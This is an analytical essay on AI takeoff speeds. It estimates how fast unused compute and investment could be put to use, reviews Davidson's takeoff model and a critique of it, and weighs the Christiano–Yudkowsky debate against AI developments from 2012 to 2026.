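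In November 2026 the Bank of England warned about borrowing for AI. Such borrowing spreads the risk to people who never chose to invest in the technology. Wachter and Wachter point out that if managers have overestimated how productive AI will be, their companies may fail to pay interest on their debts and perhaps go bankrupt.

Lenders get back only what they lent plus interest, so they have less reason than shareholders to bet on a small chance of an enormous gain. Oracle is an example of how heavily the spending now depends on lenders. Wachter and Wachter estimate that its capital expenditure will reach $105 billion in 2027, more than the $90 billion of revenue the company forecasts for its 2027 financial year.

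## Does late recognition cause a jump or a steep ramp?

A company that decides to spend its unused resources still has to turn them into a working model. A simple formula roughly estimates how long that takes, and therefore whether capability will jump or climb steeply.

### How long catching up takes

Suppose that when developers recognise an opportunity, they could afford to use S orders of magnitude more than they do. Their use then grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The affordable ceiling rises as well, by k a year, because chips improve and budgets grow. The gap closes at the difference between the two rates, so

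time to catch up = S ÷ (g − k)

Take a hundredfold slack, so S is 2, and let use grow tenfold a year, so g is 1. That is roughly how fast the largest training runs grew between AlexNet and DeepMind's Go programs of 2017. If chips improve by 49 per cent a year and budgets grow by 70 per cent, the ceiling rises about 2.5-fold a year, which makes k about 0.4. Then

2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3 years

To catch up in six months, developers would need a g of 4.4, or about 160 times as much compute by the end of that period. A company could do this with chips it already owns only if its largest run had been using less than 1 per cent of them. By the estimate that Transformer quoted, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 40 per cent of OpenAI's chips, so using all of them would provide about 2.5 times as much compute.

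How long the slack lasts is sensitive to how fast the largest training runs grow and how fast the compute that budgets can buy grows. After GPT-3, the largest runs grew by about 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, the hundredfold slack that Andy Jones described in 2020 would have lasted over four years if chips had improved but budgets had stayed flat, and almost nine years if budgets had grown by 70 per cent a year.

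Slack can also be converted into years of earlier progress, the unit for measuring jumps. If training compute had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a hundredfold increase would equal four years of growth. Even if it all arrived overnight, it would fall well short of a ten-year jump, which would take a 100,000-fold increase. Counting better methods as part of earlier progress makes the jump smaller, because the earlier trend was then faster. If methods had been adding the equivalent of another 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a hundredfold increase in compute would equal only about two years of progress.

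The same amount of slack equals more years of growth in a slow-moving field. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly twelve years. This makes a jump more likely in a neglected field, even without the extra slack that neglect may leave.

Slack also takes time to build up. If nobody increases their use while the ceiling rises by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, five orders of slack take 12.5 years to accumulate. If only chips improve and budgets stay flat, it takes 29 years. A recognition lag of two or three years is too short to build up enough slack for a ten-year jump, unless most of the slack was already there when the capability became feasible.

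### What could still produce a jump

All this assumes that developers need more computing power and that capability rises steadily with its logarithm. But a new method might need no extra hardware. If one suddenly made existing chips 100,000 times as effective, developers could use the gain without waiting for new chip factories. The known gains are much smaller. For a model like GPT-3, DeepMind's better balance of training text and parameters was equivalent to using about two and a half times as much compute, and the first reasoning models were equivalent to nine to fifteen months of progress.

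A developer could also work in secret, so that outsiders see a jump when it reveals the result, even though its own progress was gradual. Suppose its compute grows by one order of magnitude a year while everyone else's grows by half an order. After two years of secrecy, it would reveal four years' worth of progress at everyone else's rate, which would put it two years ahead. To emerge ten years ahead, it would have to keep its work secret for ten years.

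Steady improvement can also look sudden if an ability is useless below some threshold. Aeroplanes, for example, could not cross the Atlantic until their range was long enough. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a debate about how abruptly AI will advance, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Growth from 5 to 15 in one year results only in a paper in a minor journal, while growth from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. Hardly anyone outside the field would notice the early years.

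Finally, AI might speed up AI research, in which case g rises over time. Paul Christiano sketched how this might go once AI had doubled the speed of research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, each contains one year of progress at the original pace. Ten doublings would then produce ten years of progress in just under twelve months, with the last five years of progress taking eleven days. Each step would follow from the one before, but people would have very little time to act between the last ones. Real research would slow down well before then if it had to wait for experiments or new chips.

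### Davidson's model of the wake-up

The best-known attempt to quantify this is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of it. He calls this period takeoff. A task counts as automatable if companies could profitably hand it over to AI after at most a year of adjustments, whether or not they have done so.

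Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. One FLOP with 2025 methods might be worth ten with 2020 methods. In his central case, AI that can do everything takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 methods, and AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks takes 10³². The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He bases the estimate on loose comparisons, such as how much more GPT-3 could do than GPT-2 and how abilities vary with brain size in people and animals.

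In the model, recognition happens on a single date, the wake-up, when AI can automate 6 per cent of tasks. Annual growth then rises from about 4 per cent to 17 per cent for chip research resources, and from 20 per cent to 25 per cent for the AI software research workforce. After the wake-up, worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and developers devote a rapidly rising share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run.

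That last change matters most at first, because redirecting chips is faster than making them. Davidson says the share roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, though his growth rate of 72 per cent, compounded continuously, is closer to a doubling. The effective compute of the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising, and by about 0.4 once it stops.

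A gap of two orders therefore takes

2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9 years

About half of that gain comes from redirected chips and the rest from more spending, better chips and better methods. If developers had already redirected all the chips they could, the same gap would take five years to close. The speedup is smaller for larger gaps. By Davidson's rough calculation, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years to close, compared with ten at the slower rate.

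Late recognition therefore shortens takeoff by around two years, because the easy redirection happens during takeoff. If the wake-up comes long before AI can do 20 per cent of tasks, developers use up that redirection early and takeoff is slower.

AI's own contribution to research has a larger effect. When AI automates half of an activity's tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. If AI also does far more of the automated tasks than people did, output might rise eightfold. Davidson applies the same reasoning to research on chips and software. In his central case, removing this contribution from the full model lengthens takeoff from about five years to twelve.

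He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, a tenth of the simulations took 0.8 years or less, and another tenth took at least 12.5. In a version where fully capable AI is much easier to build, the median fell to 1.7 years, because there is a smaller gap to cross and developers have more chips they haven't yet redirected. But *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow and continuous takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon. Both effects could be real, since an earlier start also gives unused hardware less time to accumulate.

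The model can't produce a true jump, because Davidson assumes that capabilities improve continuously with effective compute and research. He considered the arguments for jumps separately and tentatively gave about a 6 per cent chance to a jump worth more than ten years of progress somewhere around human ability. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than about ten months at 20 per cent, so most of his probability for a very fast transition doesn't come from a ten-year jump, though the difference might not matter to people living through a ten-month ramp.

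### The real surge in investment

The 2023 surge in investment began much earlier in AI's development than Davidson's wake-up. His report put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year and concluded that AI could automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks. He estimated that automating 1 per cent would be worth about $0.5 trillion a year, so his 6 per cent threshold for the wake-up corresponds to about $3 trillion a year. Investors were already increasing their spending when AI was worth a small fraction of that.

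Investors were therefore late relative to what was feasible but early relative to AI's effect on the economy.

The surge also took a different form. The table compares the three years after the model's wake-up with 2022 to 2025. It uses Nvidia's data-centre revenue as a stand-in for chip spending and compares GPT-4's training run with Grok 4's.

| Quantity | Davidson's model after wake-up | What happened, 2022 to 2025 |
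|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | Doubles in three years | Rose about 13-fold |
| Share of the world's AI compute in the largest run | Rises at least 8-fold in three years | Roughly doubled* |
| Growth in the largest run's physical compute | About 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | About 0.5 orders of magnitude a year* |

(An asterisk marks an estimate.)

The second row is the least certain. If chips run at a third of their peak speed, GPT-4's training took about 0.4 per cent of what the world's AI chips could do in a year, and Grok 4's took about 0.7 per cent. Either figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but the share clearly didn't triple every year. Total spending rose much faster than Davidson expected, but developers concentrated it much less in their largest runs, so those runs grew about as fast as in his model.

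Much of the money went on running models for customers and on experiments, so some of it could still be redirected to larger training runs. If one developer could raise its share of the world's AI compute from 0.7 to 10 per cent, its largest run would grow 14-fold without any new chips. But it would have to outbid everyone else using those chips, which would have been very expensive during the 2026 shortage.

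Davidson's forecast for total spending was too low partly because he based it on how fast the chip industry and wartime weapons production had grown. He acknowledges that his model doesn't explain why anyone invests. The growth rates before and after the wake-up are assumptions, so the model can show what a late wake-up would do but not whether to expect one.

### The published critique

A critic who examined the model's code found a problem with how it sets the date of the wake-up. Users choose how much compute it takes to automate all tasks and how large the gap down to 20 per cent is. The code then fills in the rest of the curve with a fixed formula. If G is the gap, written as a ratio, the requirement for the first 5 per cent of tasks is

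compute for 5 per cent = compute for 100 per cent ÷ G^1.36

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected but leaves the requirement for 20 per cent unchanged. G then also rises 1,000-fold, and the requirement for the first 5 per cent falls about 12-fold. The wake-up comes almost two and a half years sooner, although the user has learned nothing about the easy tasks.

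The critic rewrote the curve so that the easy tasks no longer depended on the hard ones. With the new curve, the same change in assumptions did not move the wake-up, and takeoff took eleven years instead of 8.6. Davidson had linked the easy and hard tasks because, if the harder tasks are close together in difficulty, the easier ones may be too. But that is a guess, and few readers would know that the model includes it.

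The critic also objects more broadly that changing one number at a time in the model may not show how the world would behave. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of building AI that can do everything, a slower takeoff means it arrives sooner, because weaker systems help with the research for longer. The critic replied that the causes of a slow takeoff might also delay the arrival of such AI. For instance, if AI is hard to fit into companies' work, it may also be hard to use in research, so both stages would take longer. A shortage of good training data might have the same effect by disappointing investors halfway through.

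These objections make the model's dates unreliable, especially the date of the wake-up. They matter less for the simple result about redirecting chips, which follows from the growth rates and would hold under either version of the curve.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether money arrives in time

Davidson added the wake-up to his model as an assumption. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether something like it would happen early enough to keep progress smooth.

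Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already be extremely valuable. Investors will therefore fund it, expecting to profit. By the time the more powerful system arrives, many companies will have spent heavily on its predecessors and found the easy improvements. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

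The argument implies that large jumps happen mainly where little money is at stake. Christiano attributed the sudden progress in computer Go to a change in who was working on it. The best programs had come from individuals and small teams until DeepMind put a large laboratory's resources into the problem. A field that already receives hundreds of billions of dollars can't jump in this way, because no newcomer can outspend the existing developers by a similar factor.

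Yudkowsky answered that investors can put plenty of money into a field and still miss the idea that matters. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size was trying to build anything like it. He also cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor as prototypes that came from outside the main flow of investment. In his view, Christiano's argument works only if everyone knows which path leads to powerful AI and how profitable it will be. He thought it entirely possible that somebody would spend $1 billion on the right path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

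He also argued that a slightly worse system can be much less useful. Before the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, nobody had built one that flew 80 per cent as well. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, but they don't have even 10 per cent of our technology.

Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could release a great deal of unused potential. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, and whose sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it opens one. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected them to find such easy gains early. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution selected for, humans show that a fairly small change to a brain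 can open up many new abilities at once. He thought AI developers might come across a similar change.

They disagreed in the same way about AI that improves itself. Christiano expected that a system mediocre at this would come before a great one and would already speed up research. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a 0.2 per cent difference in how many new neutrons each one produces can completely change the result. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in the same number of generations and keeps growing until something stops it.

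The comparison between AI research and a nuclear chain reaction is weaker than it looks. A chain reaction has a sharp threshold because neutrons are constantly lost, whereas improvements to software mostly stay in place. People also keep doing research when AI contributes only a little. AI's contribution can therefore grow gradually, adding 1 per cent to the pace of research, then 10, then 100. A threshold is still possible if research has some step that people can't speed up and AI can't yet do.

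### GPT-3 and the choice of measure

The two sides could disagree about whether the same model was a jump. Matthew Barnett, a reader of the debate, pointed out that the GPT models had continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used that measure to predict what the models would be able to do.

Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, because a smooth line that nobody can connect to real abilities gives no warning, even if historians can draw it afterwards. Christiano said he was happy to forecast things people care about, such as revenue and the jobs that AI performs, and expected those to change gradually as well.

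Christiano gave one such forecast for coding assistants, guessing that their annual revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. From 2021, that would have meant at most about $160 million by 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code alone reached annualised revenue of $1 billion that November, within a year of its launch, so Christiano was much too cautious about the speed. Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a huge leap in two. His view was compatible with this result, but also with almost any other.

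Events favoured Christiano on total investment. He described a future in which companies spent hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI, while Yudkowsky doubted that regulation would leave enough profitable uses to justify that spending. The five large cloud companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI.

The record supports Yudkowsky more than Christiano on whether people recognise opportunities late. Investment usually came after a public demonstration, such as a contest win or a popular product, and several working methods had been published years earlier. Christiano said that AI laboratories' failure to invest in scaling looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though he saw more evidence against it. But Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the overlooked opportunity to be enormous, and the ones that developers later found were worth a few years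 of progress at most. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad, the only clear bet they could agree on, do little to distinguish the two views.

### Whether to use up slack on purpose

If unused potential makes later progress more abrupt, it might be safer to use it sooner. Christiano made this argument about RLHF, the training on human preferences that turned GPT-3 into a more helpful model. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes him as saying that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, with "faster and more abrupt change later". Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly separate using up existing potential from discovering new capabilities. A researcher who intends only to use existing potential may end up discovering new capabilities, and if many researchers follow Christiano's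 reasoning, their small accelerations add up.

ChatGPT shows why the effect of late recognition is hard to judge. It used up one overhang, the cheap training that made an existing model pleasant to talk to, but it also drew investors' attention to a much larger one, the money not yet being spent on AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The reply was that RLHF deserved little of the credit or blame, because training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well.

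An early start reduces S in the formula but makes every later capability arrive sooner. Christiano's argument is strongest for oversights that somebody would soon correct anyway at little expense, since leaving them uncorrected delays later capabilities very little. It is much weaker when the next step depends on persuading someone to build a power station.

### The AI cases side by side

The table sets out the cases by the quantities in the formula. An asterisk marks an estimate.

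| Case | Slack | Recognition lag | Time to use the slack | Visible steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 2012 | At least 100-fold in compute* | At most 2 or 3 years* | About 5 years, with compute rising 200,000-fold* | Each year's ImageNet winner | Ramp, though the first step might count as a jump |
| Scaling language models, 2017–20 | About 300-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3* | At most 2.5 years at OpenAI* | 15 months | Models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters | Very steep ramp |
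| Investment after GPT-3 | About 100-fold in money* | About 2.5 years for most investors | 3.5 years from GPT-3, including the lag | PaLM and GPT-4 | Ramp, close to the earlier trend |
| Computing build-out, 2023–26 | About 8-fold in processor production, little in packaging or memory* | Weeks for Microsoft, about 2 years for chip factories* | Unfinished | Quarterly chip sales | Ramp, with sales about a year ahead of trend* |
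| Reasoning models, 2024–25 | About 170-fold in compute for reinforcement learning* | About 1 year at OpenAI* | About 11 months* | Thirteen successive record-holders | One-off rise of 9 to 15 months, then a steeper ramp* |
| Coding agents, 2025–26 | Unknown | Weeks for leading programmers, longer for most companies* | Months* | METR's time horizons | Ramp in ability, sudden rise in use |

The slack entries are the least certain, because they depend on a judgment about what a determined developer could have done. The lag entries are mostly upper limits. The outcomes are more certain, because they come from published scores and sales.

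### Why some cases were faster than others

The fastest cases needed no new factories. Language models grew 300-fold in 15 months because developers could move them onto the kind of hardware other AI projects already used. At about threefold a year, that growth would have taken five years, so language models ended up nearly four years ahead of that trend. Reasoning models also started on chips and base models that developers already had. The build-out has been slowest where it required new factories and power stations.

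The cases also differ in who had to be convinced. Before GPT-3 it was mainly researchers, and afterwards executives and investors. With coding agents it was the users, who could test a new model in an afternoon. This difference may explain why the lag shrank from years to weeks, but the figures don't measure quite the same thing.

The six cases are also not independent tests. OpenAI is central to most of them, and each boom funded the resources used in the next. Investors who had seen ChatGPT succeed were more willing to believe in reasoning models and agents. The later cases therefore show how a closely watched, well-funded field behaves, and a neglected field may behave differently.

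The field came closest to a large jump in 2012, when it was still small. Training compute grew by 5.3 orders of magnitude in the five years between AlexNet and DeepMind's Go programs, which would have taken about 31 years at the pre-2010 rate. If Google had been able and willing to spend on that scale in the month after AlexNet's victory, the largest training run would have jumped three decades ahead of its trend, though nobody yet had the methods or data to make good use of that much compute.
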